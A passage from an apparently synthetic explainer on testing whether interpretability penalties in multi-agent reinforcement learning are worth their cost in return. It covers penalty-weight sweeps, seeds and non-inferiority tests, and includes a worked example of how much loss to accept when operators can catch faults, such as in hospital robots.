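3. **Sweep λ over a wide range, including zero.** Values such as 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 should show where the policy starts to change, and a finer sweep can follow. The bound on lost return can't replace the sweep, and neither can a single weight per task, which is all that Kailas and colleagues tried.

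4. **Measure explanation quality at every λ.** *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots return against the complexity that each trained policy actually reached, which is more informative than plotting it against the weight. Complexity there means how much the agent's actions depend on the state, and return fell as complexity did.

5. **Train several seeds at each λ, and tune the unpenalised team just as carefully.** Five weights with five seeds each make 25 training runs. The best-looking weight will partly be a lucky one, so train new seeds at that weight and at zero before drawing conclusions.

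6. **Report every task measure for the whole team.** Apply a non-inferiority test to each, with the acceptable loss as its margin.

7. **Compare the result with a post-hoc explanation of the team trained at λ = 0.** If people do equally well with both, there is no reason to accept any loss of return.

The fourth step matters most if λ changes during training. *GRAIL* (2026) trains a single agent whose concepts start out close to definitions written by a language model. In the Atari game Kangaroo, gradually reducing the weight on those definitions sped up learning and made the initial weight less important. But performance improved as the concepts moved away from their definitions. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent found better versions of the concepts. It could also mean that the concepts no longer match their names, and return alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

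### How much loss to accept

The acceptable loss depends on what a better explanation would prevent. Suppose a team earns 100 per episode, and one episode in 200 has a fault that costs 400. With a post-hoc explanation, operators prevent 30% of these faults. With a policy trained to be interpretable, they prevent 50%. The interpretable policy then saves an average of

$$\frac{1}{200} \times 400 \times (0.5 - 0.3) = 0.4$$

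per episode, so it is worth giving up at most 0.4 of return for it. If each fault cost 4,000, the limit would be 4. These numbers are invented, and a real team's operators would have to estimate theirs from trials with people. Even rough estimates would show whether the limit should be nearer 0.1% or 10%.

Higher stakes make it more valuable to catch a fault, but they also make poor performance more harmful, so they don't always justify a larger loss of return. If the penalty makes robots slower, a hospital might gladly accept that if staff could then tell when a robot is about to go wrong. If it makes them collide more often, the hospital should accept almost no increase, because the explanations would have to prevent more harm than the extra collisions cause. The hospital should therefore set a much tighter limit on collisions than on time.

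The other factor is what a person can do with the explanation. An operator who can stop a robot or correct one of its concepts before it acts may prevent harm altogether, which can justify a noticeable loss. AE-MAPPO responds to a latency spike in 18 milliseconds, so nobody can read its explanation before the decision takes effect. Operators can still use the explanation afterwards to find the cause of the spike and prevent another. But by then they also have time to run a slower post-hoc explainer on the best-performing policy, so AE-MAPPO's 5.8-point loss would be justified only if its own explanations led to better repairs than the post-hoc ones.
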